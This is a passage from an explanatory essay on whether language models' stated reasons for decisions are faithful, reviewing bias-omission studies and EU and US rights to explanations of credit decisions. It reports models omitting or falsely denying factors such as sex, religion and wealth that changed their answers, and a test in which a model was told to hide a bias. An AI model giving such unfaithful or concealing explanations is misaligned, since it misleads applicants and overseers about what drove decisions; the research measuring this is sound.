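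Matton and colleagues give a hiring example inspired by that work. GPT-3.5 compared two applicants for a nursing job, a man of 54 and a woman of 26, and chose the woman in 74 percent of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the applicants' sexes and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 percent of the time. The explanations never cited gender, but they cited traits and skills more than 80 percent of the time and age more than 60 percent. One explanation favoured the younger applicant for her problem-solving skills, and another, after the swap, favoured the older one for her experience.

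To measure such omissions, Matton and colleagues first measure how far an edit shifts the model's answers:

D = Σ P′(y) ln(P′(y) / P(y))

P(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y to the original question, and P′(y) is the probability after the edit. In the nursing example, the swap raises one applicant's share from 26 to 70 percent and lowers the other's from 74 to 30 percent, so D is about 0.42. D would be zero if the edit had no effect. Each factor has an average D over its possible edits and a rate at which the explanations imply that it mattered. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between these two numbers across its factors. The score is 1 if explanations cite factors in proportion to their influence.

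The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, running each question 50 times, and used a statistical model to pool information from similar factors in different questions.

| Model | 30 social-bias questions | 30 medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The scores are imprecise because there were so few questions. The 90 percent interval for the score of 0.75 runs from 0.42 to 1, so the ranking of the models is uncertain.

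In one question, a rich man is double-checking an oven while a low-income man asks for help with measurements, and GPT-4o has to say who is generally incompetent. It almost always answered "undetermined". Its explanations always cited what the men were doing, which had an effect of 0.03, and never cited their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When the question didn't mention wealth, GPT-4o often chose the man who had asked for help, although the question was just as ambiguous. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training made the model avoid choosing a person when the question mentioned a social group. If so, the developers may have intended the influence that the explanations omitted.

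A model can also score high while omitting an important factor. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on this question, even though wealth had an effect of 0.28 and the model cited it only 2 percent of the time.

One medical question was about a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers, at 0.32, but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations. It nearly always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, whose effects were 0.07 and 0.10. A doctor who relied on these explanations would misjudge which facts mattered to the recommendation.

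### Hiring, lending and admissions files

Arcuschin and colleagues applied a similar test to seven models from 2025, using 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. One language model proposed factors that might matter, without seeing any decisions. It also specified how to strengthen or remove each factor, which gave two versions of an application.

They ran each version only once and relied on the number of files to average out randomness. Random changes should favour each version about equally often, so they used McNemar's test to look for an imbalance. Suppose the two versions receive different decisions in 300 of 2,500 loan files. By chance alone, the male version would be the one approved in about 150 of these, with a standard deviation of about 9. If it is approved in 195 and rejected in 105, sex almost certainly affects the decisions, and the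 male version's approval rate is 3.6 points higher. This result describes the whole set of files and doesn't show whether sex affected the decision in Ana's case.

They counted an influence as unmentioned if at most 30 percent of the responses in these changed pairs cited it as a justification. The table lists some of the influences they found.

| Task | Factor in the favoured version | Model | Higher acceptance rate |
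|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Female applicant | GPT-4.1 | 2.9 points |
| Hiring | Black-sounding name | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 points |
| Loans | Minority religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 points |
| Loans | Proficient English | Gemma 3 27B | 4.8 points |
| Loans | Formal tone | Gemma 3 27B | 4.4 points |
| Admissions | Female applicant | QwQ-32B | 6.0 points |

Every detected gender effect that the models' reasons left unmentioned favoured women, and every such race or ethnicity effect favoured the minority group. If the model at Ana's lender favoured men, it would differ from the models tested, but its reasons could omit sex just as easily.

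In one pair of loan files, an added sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. One response described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, while the other described the same ratio as outweighed by creditworthiness. Religion appeared as a justification in only 12.4 percent of the responses where it changed the decision.

Arcuschin and colleagues describe their effect sizes as lower bounds because their strict tests suppress borderline findings. Strict tests make their count of influences conservative, but the sizes may still be too high, because measured differences large enough to pass such tests tend to overstate the true effects. A third of the detected effects also have 95 percent confidence intervals that include zero. Karvonen and Marks had earlier found larger effects, of 6 to 12 points, in the same hiring data, and reported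 that effects shrink when a model writes out its reasoning before deciding.

The method can also catch deliberate concealment. In 40 trials, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to apply a particular bias without revealing it in the text, and the method detected the bias in 34. It missed the other six because the software that checked whether the text mentioned the hidden factor mistook ordinary financial reasoning for a mention.

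*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the quality of the justifications language models write varies with the person's demographic group. Two applicants who receive the same decision could therefore get unequal help in understanding it.

### Reasons that deny an influence

A language model can also mention a factor in its reasons but deny that it mattered. Grok 4.1 Fast often wrote about applicants' demographics, and in loan files it described them as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Arcuschin and colleagues count such a denial as a mention. But if changing the applicant's ethnicity changes the decision, the denial is false and misleads the recipient more than leaving ethnicity out would, so an auditor should count denials separately from other mentions.

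*Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) tested language models, including the now old GPT-3.5, on simulated immigration decisions. The models wrote that gender should not influence such decisions, but their choices slightly favored female candidates. A model's general statement of principle is therefore weak evidence about its individual decisions.

### Edits that change several things at once

In the lender's formula, sex is a single entry, but in a résumé it may show in hobbies, memberships and phrasing. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tested this for cultural background with 620 résumés and nine language models. Without the identifying fields, the remaining prose still revealed the applicant's group at an overall rate of 0.757. An auditor who changes only a name may therefore leave prose that points to the original group, and underestimate the effect of group membership.

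Rewriting the prose as well creates the opposite problem, because the new version may sound more fluent or more experienced. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) changes only the first and last names within each of its 24,024 pairs of fictitious Black and White candidates for 6,006 real job postings. But even a name can suggest social class as well as race.

Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model check whether each edit changed anything besides the intended factor, and discarded 42 percent of the proposed factors as a result. Some odd edits still passed, such as a Hindu affiliation for an applicant called Miguel Garcia. An auditor can estimate how much the editing matters by swapping one woman's name for another's. If that changes the approval rate as much as substituting a man's name does, the result is little evidence that sex affected the decisions.

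Medical files pose another difficulty because changing a fact may change the correct answer. Matton and colleagues removed clinical facts instead of altering them, since it was hard to judge what a small change in a measure such as heart function should imply.

The form of the question can also create a difference. *Beyond the Name* made 41,717 pairwise comparisons of résumés and found that forcing the model to choose one from each pair produced a ratio of 0.39 between two groups' selection rates. That is far below the 0.8 rule of thumb mentioned earlier, but the format and the order of the résumés caused it, not bias. The auditor can reduce this risk by submitting each file separately, as a lender would, or by presenting every pair in both orders.

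These results apply only to the versions tested. Matton and colleagues, for example, used the 13 May 2024 version of GPT-4o. If a lender rents its model, the vendor may have withdrawn the version that refused Ana. The lender would still have logs of what the model wrote, but nobody could run the edited file through it.

### Asking the model what would have changed its answer

In the second use of counterfactuals, the model itself proposes the change. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) introduced a way to check such changes in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* The model answers a question, edits the input so that its answer should change, and then answers the edited version. They found that the results depended on the model, the task and the kind of explanation.

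An edit can pass this check and still be much larger than necessary. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) measured both problems in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. They limited three prediction tasks to two to four inputs each so that they could run every possible case. The income task, for example, combined 80 ages with 24 levels of education, giving 1,920 cases. Seven models predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000, then proposed a case that would get the opposite answer. The researchers checked every proposal in a fresh conversation so that the first answer could not influence the second.

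Because the researchers knew the model's answer for every case, they could also find the nearest valid case, z*. For an original case z and a proposal z′, the excess distance is

d(z, z′) − d(z, z*)

Here d is Gower's distance, which divides each change by the feature's range and averages the results. For Ana's file under the original formula, the nearest approved case has €6,000 more income, at a distance of 0.06/3 = 0.02. The explanation that she would have got the loan with €90,000 a year and thirty years in her job is valid, but its excess distance is about 0.41.

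The models made proposals like that one. In the house-price task, when OpenAI's o3 was given no instruction about the size of the change, its proposals were always valid but overshot by 0.42 on average. Asked for a house worth more than $1.5 million, it returned the largest one possible in 46 percent of cases. When told to make the smallest change, it made much closer proposals, but only around 40 percent of them were valid. The table shows how far o3's valid proposals overshot and how often it found a nearest case.

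| o3 | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess distance, any change | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Excess distance, smallest change requested | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Found a nearest case, any change | 4.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Found a nearest case, smallest change requested | 26.2% | 23.9% | 17.5% |

Across all seven models, average validity in the income task fell from 97 to 36 percent when the instructions asked for the smallest change. An applicant who followed such advice would usually be refused again, but a claim test would expose the faulty advice.

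Mayne and colleagues suggest that the failures arise mainly because models struggle to predict their own answers. DeepSeek-R1 70B's written reasoning often referred to an external model's decisions, and instructing it to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21 to 23 percent. Standard training rewards models for predicting text and completing tasks, but not for predicting what they would answer in a separate conversation. Random variation explains few of the failures, since 91 percent of Llama 3.3 70B's invalid proposals in the income task failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Difficulty with the distance formula is not the main cause either, since o3 picked the nearest of four cases in all 1,000 trials.

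### Whether larger and newer models do better

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have repeated this test on later models. The closest evidence is *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), which compared ten models. The models edited film reviews to reverse their own judgment of whether a review was positive, and edited short texts to change whether a given statement followed from them. On the film reviews, the share of successful edits rose from 4 percent for the smallest Llama model to 89 percent for the largest. Across the experiments, the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

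Larger models are clearly better at changing their own answers. But the models tested came from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, which are no newer than most of those in the 2025 study. The researchers also measured how much of the original text survived, not how close the edit was to the smallest that would work. The trade-off between valid and small changes may therefore persist in newer models.

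Kalyvas and colleagues also found that instructions can make an explanation look better while making it less accurate. In one condition, the model first listed the words behind its judgment and then edited only those. For the largest Qwen model on film reviews, these edits kept more of the original text and better matched the words people had marked as important, but the share of successful edits fell from 94 to 83 percent.

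### Written reasons as predictions

The evidence so far might suggest that self-explanations are worthless, but Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) disagree in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reason that a faithful explanation should help someone predict the model's other decisions. In their test, another language model sees a case and the answer to it, then predicts the answer to a similar case, once with the explanation and once without. If a₀ is its accuracy without the explanation and a₁ its accuracy with it, the gain is

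(a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

Raising accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, for instance, removes 9 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 30 percent.

The study tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, with five models as predictors. Most of the cases came from real records about health, income and business, and the two cases in a pair differed in at most two inputs. Explanations improved predictions for every model, by 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanation helped 1.7 to 4.3 points more than one from a different model that had given the same answer. This small advantage suggests that self-explanations carry some information that an outsider could not infer from the answer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) ran a related test with human users as well as language models and also found positive results.

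These findings are compatible with the poor counterfactuals in the 2025 study. A model's explanation can be right that income matters but wrong about the exact income at which the model's answer changes. Ana could use such an explanation to learn what sort of applicant the lender prefers, but she should not plan around a figure in it.

An average gain is also weak protection against fabrication. Sex changes few of the possible decisions under the lender's original formula, so an explanation that described the other two inputs perfectly and left out sex would help with almost every prediction. Mayne and colleagues found that between 5 and 15 percent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. The model chose to stay on course, citing a principle of not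 taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men.

In the income task, however, misleading explanations were more likely when education or occupation changed, but not when sex, race or age did. This suggests that many errors come from the difficulty of describing a complicated judgment. Random answers explained only part of the problem. For Qwen3-32B, knowing its most likely answers perfectly would have given a gain of 78 percent, while its explanations gave 36 percent.

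### When rules decide and the model writes the letter

A provider can also make the decision with a formula or a set of rules and use a language model only to word the reason. Arunkumar (2026) tested this in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* with 20 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and seven sets of rules for computer access and American public benefits. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the limit and owned a suitable home. Either fact alone disqualified it, but Gemma 4 12B cited only the assets. If the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

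Arunkumar counted an explanation as useful if some change to the facts it cited would reverse the decision. When several rules could each cause a refusal, the strongest models gave useful explanations in 92 to 99 percent of cases, and the smallest in 23 to 70 percent. With four or more separate reasons for refusal, the strongest models averaged 84 percent. Checking whether the cited reason was true did no better than chance at identifying useful explanations, because changing the facts behind a true reason could still leave another reason for refusal.

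This measure is lenient, because it does not require the explanation to state a change that would reverse the decision. When three of the smaller models were told to state exactly what the person should change, following their advice reversed the decision in only 17 to 21 percent of cases.

A provider that controls the rules can avoid much of this by computing the reasons first and giving them to the language model. When given every reason, the same three models gave useful explanations in 95 percent of cases on average. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) also supports this approach for credit models. When language models had to infer which inputs mattered most, their rankings generally agreed poorly with those computed from the credit model itself.

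## What the law requires of a stated reason

A right to a reason protects Ana only if the reason must be true and someone can check it. Laws differ on both points, on whether the lender must give its main reason, and on whether it must tell her what would have changed the decision. The European Union has a right to an explanation of automated decisions, and the United States has required lenders to give reasons since the 1970s. Both forbid some kinds of discrimination, whatever reasons the lender gives.

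### A refused phone contract in Vienna

The leading European case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It began when a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman referred to as CK, after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to supply this information, and the agency went to court, claiming that its method was a trade secret.

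A federal court ruled in 2019 that the agency had told CK too little. The agency had sent her a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". But the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough, so CK went to Vienna's administrative court.

The Vienna court saw clear signs that the agency had given CK false information. The agency had told her that her credit standing was very good, yet the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The court asked the Court of Justice whether CK was entitled to enough information to check the agency's account. It reasoned that otherwise any company could give false information and the right would be worthless.

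An expert advising the Vienna court had said the agency should disclose CK's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores the agency had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could verify this information. If Ana had such a list from her own lender, she could look for Ben in it.

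### The procedure "actually applied"

On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A false explanation therefore breaks the law, and so does a true explanation of a model that did not make the decision. The Court added that a company must explain even a complicated system, and that it cannot just send a complex formula or describe every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. Ana's lender uses a formula with only three terms, so it could presumably still print the formula in her letter.

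The Court told the Vienna court that an explanation could be sufficiently transparent and intelligible if it showed how far a variation in CK's data would have led to a different result. A counterfactual is therefore one acceptable form of explanation, but it is not compulsory. The judgment also does not require a company to identify the main reason for a decision or the smallest change that would have altered it.

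Another passage does more to prevent selective explanations, because it requires the explanation to let people understand which of their personal data the company used in the decision. Ana's letter about income fails because it doesn't tell her that the lender also used her sex and her years in the job. A lender that scored applicants by postcode would have to disclose that it used postcodes, but not that most people in the favoured postcodes belong to the ethnic majority.

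On the contradiction in CK's case, the Court held that she could obtain the real credit profile through her right of access to her own data. If the real result differed from the one the agency had given her, the agency also had to explain how it reached the real one. But the Court gave CK no way to test that explanation herself. She still could not query the model, and the judgment does not require the agency to give her the expert's list.

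### Trade secrets and other people's records

An authority or a court can see more than CK can. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the recipient may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice found this incompatible with the GDPR, which requires the interests to be weighed in each case.

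A judge could therefore search the expert's list for contradictions even if CK never saw it. The GDPR also lets data protection authorities obtain all the information they need for their work. Neither the GDPR right nor the judgment sets out how to confirm that the model a company hands over is the one it used for the decision, so an authority would need the logs or commitments described earlier.

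The right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled similarly that year on Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts over suspected fraud, finding that the staff involved had played little more than a symbolic part. But if a loan officer gives real thought to Ana's file, she may have no right to an explanation under the GDPR.

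### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act fills part of this gap. Under the European Commission's online text of *Article 86*, a person can demand an explanation of a decision that an organisation made "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The right applies even if a human made the final decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

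The lender would have to give Ana "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This suits a decision shared between a model and an officer, because the explanation has to cover both. The article does not expressly require accuracy, although a false explanation could hardly be meaningful. It also does not mention what would have changed the outcome or give Ana a way to check the explanation. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so fully automated refusals still fall mainly under the GDPR.

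Critics and supporters disagree about how much the article adds. A piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the article's practical effect may be limited because the GDPR right overshadows it. The European consumer organisation BEUC campaigned for the article, and argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (BEUC, 2026) that explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. Enforcement is another open question. The Austrian Sozialministerium's legal opinion, *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten Art. 86 KI-VO*, examines how affected people could enforce the right themselves, and considers claims for damages under data protection and equal treatment law.

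The starting date is also uncertain. The AI Act began to apply generally on 2 August 2026. Shortly before that, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed three sections on high-risk systems in Chapter III. For credit scoring and the other uses that Article 86 covers, those sections now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and Holistic AI's copy of the amended *Article 113* gives no later date for it, so on a literal reading the right has applied since August 2026.

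However, the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among the postponed sections. A lender could argue that no credit model will count as high-risk until December 2027. The reasons for the delay weaken this argument. The European Union cites late technical standards and national authorities that do not yet exist, but a lender doesn't need a technical standard to describe how it reached a decision. Still, until a court settles the point, a lender could use this argument to refuse an Article 86 request.

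The Omnibus also makes some omission tests easier to run lawfully. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that organisations may now process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect bias in any AI system, but do not have to. The GDPR treats ethnicity, but not sex, as sensitive data, so the change helps a lender that wants to test whether its postcodes stand in for ethnicity.

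### American refusal letters

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives refused applicants a right to "specific reasons". Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to state the principal reasons. A letter is not enough if it states only that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score or did not meet the lender's internal standards. The official commentary on the regulation adds that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant would not see how it relates to repayment.

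The reasons must therefore be true and important. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender can state "length of employment" without giving the number of years that would have changed the decision. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but describes more than four as unlikely to help.

Applicants can sue over a defective notice, and federal agencies can examine lenders' records. Lenders must keep most consumer applications, and the information they used to evaluate them, for 25 months after notifying the applicant. None of these rules lets Ana submit queries. Testing for discrimination is also harder than in Europe in one respect, because American lenders generally may not ask applicants for their race or sex, except in cases such as mortgages and voluntary self-tests.

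### Principal reasons for Ana's refusal

Suppose American law applied to Ana's lender. The commentary describes two methods for picking principal reasons from a scoring system and accepts others that give substantially similar results. The first method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants. The second uses the average for applicants who scored at or just above the passing mark. In both, the principal reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average.

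The table applies both methods to Ana. The first comparison uses the five applicants described earlier and supposes that three are men. The second supposes that two people had just passed: Ben, and a woman with €34,000 and three years in her job.

| Points | Income | Years in the job | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| Average of all applicants | 33.6 | 9.2 | 3.6 |
| Ana's shortfall | 5.6 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
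| Average of those who just passed | 31 | 6 | 3 |
| Ana's shortfall | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The first method ranks income first and sex second, ahead of Ana's years in the job. The second ranks income and sex equally and drops her years in the job. A lender that gave Ana two reasons would have to name her sex under either method, and so admit to breaking the law. If it wrote "income and length of employment" instead, its notice would also be unlawful.

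Ana's principal reasons depend partly on who else applied, whereas her counterfactuals depend only on her own file and the formula. If only one of the five applicants were a man, the average for sex would be 1.2 points and sex would fall to last place, even though the lender would still have approved a man with her file. The lender could then give income and length of employment as its principal reasons and have a good argument that the notice was complete.

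Principal reasons can also reveal the effect of sex when a counterfactual does not. Changing Bea's sex would not change the decision in her case, but in the first comparison she is 3.6 points below the average for sex, as Ana is. This is her second-largest shortfall, after income at 13.6 points.

The lender also has some of the freedom described in the section on convenient explanations, because it can choose either method and decide how many reasons are "principal". In Ana's case, it can use the first method to argue that income was the only principal reason.

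### Guidance on complex algorithms

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that a lender cannot excuse a missing or vague reason by saying that its algorithm is too complicated to understand. It also warned that after-the-fact explanations of a model are only approximations, which lenders must be able to validate. In 2023 it added that a lender may not pick the nearest item from the Bureau's sample checklist if that item does not reflect the real reason. For example, a lender that cuts someone's credit because of where they shop should not simply write "purchasing history".

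The Bureau can easily withdraw such guidance, and in May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents at once. Lenders must give accurate, specific reasons whether or not either circular remains in force, because that duty comes from the Act and the regulation. In November 2025 the Bureau proposed changing Regulation B itself to remove liability for neutral rules that have discriminatory effects. That would weaken the legal case against the postcode formula, but the Bureau did not propose changing the rules on refusal letters.

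### Changing one thing at a time

Courts used counterfactuals to identify discrimination long before anyone proposed using them to explain software. A factor is a but-for cause of a decision if the decision would have been different without it. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), a case about employees fired for being gay or transgender, the US Supreme Court explained that the test is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". An auditor runs the omission test the same way.

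The Court added that a decision can have several but-for causes, and that an employer cannot avoid liability by citing another one. By the same reasoning, Ana's lender could not defend itself with the statement about €6,000 more income. Her income and her sex were both but-for causes of the refusal, and one unlawful cause is enough for liability.

European law similarly defines direct discrimination as treating a person less favourably than another "is, has been or would be treated" in a comparable situation. The words "would be" allow a comparison with a hypothetical man, so Ana would not need to find a real one like Ben.

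A British case from 1990 shows how courts can deal with a factor that stands in for sex. Mr and Mrs James, both 61, went to a council swimming pool that was free for people of pensionable age. Women got their pension at 60 and men at 65, so Mrs James swam free and Mr James paid 75p. The House of Lords asked whether he would have received the same treatment but for his sex, and held that the council had discriminated, although it only meant to help pensioners. The court in effect changed his sex and let his pensionable age change with it. An auditor who changed his recorded sex but left "not of pensionable age" in his file would have missed the discrimination.

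But-for causation helps Bea less, because the lender would also have refused a man with her file. Other rules partly fill this gap. Regulation B forbids lenders to consider sex in any system for judging creditworthiness, so the formula breaks that rule even when sex does not change the decision. In American employment law, an applicant can establish that sex was a "motivating factor" even if the employer proves that it would have rejected her anyway, but a court cannot then award her damages or the job.

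### When a stated reason is a pretext

Most employers who discriminate do not admit it, so American courts developed a way to test the reasons they give. In *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), a company refused to rehire Percy Green, a black mechanic and civil rights activist, and cited his part in an illegal protest against it. The Supreme Court accepted this as a lawful reason on its face but held that Green must have a chance to show that it was a pretext. The Court considered it especially relevant whether the company had kept or rehired white employees who had done something equally serious, since that would suggest the reason was invented.

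This method compares real people, whereas an auditor with an incoherent pair runs the decision again. Courts apply the same reasoning to jury selection. In *Foster v. Chatman* (2016), prosecutors in Georgia had removed black prospective jurors and given reasons that sounded neutral. They objected to one black woman partly because she was divorced, but did not remove three of the four divorced white candidates. In notes that the defence obtained years later, they had marked the black candidates' names. The Supreme Court found that the reasons were a pretext.

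Showing that a stated reason is false doesn't by itself prove discrimination. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the trial judge disbelieved an employer's reasons for dismissing a black employee but thought the real cause might have been a personal grudge. The Supreme Court held that a court may infer discrimination from a false reason but need not do so. The claim test has the same limit, but an auditor of software can then test directly whether sex affected the decision, whereas the judge in *Hicks* had to infer a motive.

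### State laws on automated decisions

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It will apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers, so a lender cannot avoid it just by having an employee sign off on the decision.

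Organisations will have 30 days after an adverse decision to give a plain-language explanation, according to Particle News' *Colorado narrows AI law and replaces 2024 rules with decision-focused framework*. The required content of that explanation depends partly on further rules. Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* notes that the state's attorney general must adopt rules clarifying the disclosure requirements by the day the law takes effect. These rules could determine whether a lender may choose the most convenient of several true reasons.

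Consumers may also ask for correction of inaccurate data and for meaningful human review. But only the attorney general can enforce the law, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, an organisation generally gets 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement, unless the violation was knowing or repeated, so a lender that deliberately fabricated reasons should not get this chance. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination that the 2024 law would have imposed. Ordinary claims under the state's anti-discrimination law remain possible.

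Minnesota comes closest to requiring a counterfactual. Under its consumer privacy law, in force since July 2025, people can question the result of profiling behind an important automated decision and learn the reason for the decision. Where feasible, the organisation must also tell them what they might have done to get a different decision and what they might do in future. This gives people a right to recourse, but Ana could not use it to learn that a man would have got the loan, because being a man is not an action she could have taken. The law also exempts banks and much financial data, so it would rarely apply to a loan.

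California's privacy regulator has adopted rules that let consumers ask how an automated tool reached an important decision about them. Businesses already using such tools have until January 2027 to comply. As in Europe, the rules concern the logic behind the decision and do not require businesses to identify a specific change that would reverse it.

### The Apple Card investigation

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his credit limit on Apple's new card was twenty times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Other couples reported similar differences, and customer service staff reportedly blamed the algorithm. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card.

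The department had more evidence than the bank's statements to individual customers. It interviewed people who had complained, reviewed the bank's documents, and analysed underwriting data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) concluded that men and women with similar credit characteristics had received similar outcomes, and found no evidence of unlawful discrimination. For the complaints the department examined, the bank could identify the factors behind its decisions, such as credit scores, debts and missed payments. The department nevertheless criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

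A bank assesses each person's own credit history, and spouses who share a house and a tax return may have very different ones. The couples had assumed that sharing their finances made them alike in every permitted input, but they were not, so they were not incoherent pairs. Nobody could have known this from two credit limits and a tax return. A clear explanation at the start might have prevented the suspicion, but only the applicants' records could confirm that the explanation was true.

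If women have shorter credit histories because past loans were in their husbands' names, comparing men and women with equally long histories hides that disadvantage. The postcode example illustrates the same limit. The investigation also depended on data supplied by the bank.

### Which fabrications each law reaches

The table sets these laws against the four kinds of fabrication described at the start.

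| Law | False statement | True statement that hides another | Statement about another model | System that answers auditors differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Forbidden | Forbidden if it hides which data the provider used | Forbidden | Not addressed by the right to an explanation |
| Article 86 | Forbidden by implication | Forbidden if it hides a main element | Forbidden by implication | Not addressed |
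| Regulation B | Forbidden | Forbidden if it hides a principal reason | Forbidden if the factors differ from those scored | Not addressed by the notice rules |
| Discrimination law | Evidence of a pretext | No defence if the hidden factor is a protected attribute | Evidence of a pretext | Possible evidence of intent |

Legal protection is weakest in the last column because duties to explain concern what a provider tells recipients. A lender that deceives an auditor may break other laws, such as those against misleading a regulator or concealing evidence from a court. But a volunteer researcher who queries the system has no such protection unless a contract or statute requires honest answers.

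None of these laws generally forbids cherry-picking among lawful factors. The lender could cite Ana's income rather than her years in the job because it sells a course on asking for a raise. If it also disclosed all the data it used, she would have little ground to complain under the GDPR. In the United States, the lender's self-interested choice would be correct under the first method in the commentary, because that method would make income her principal reason.
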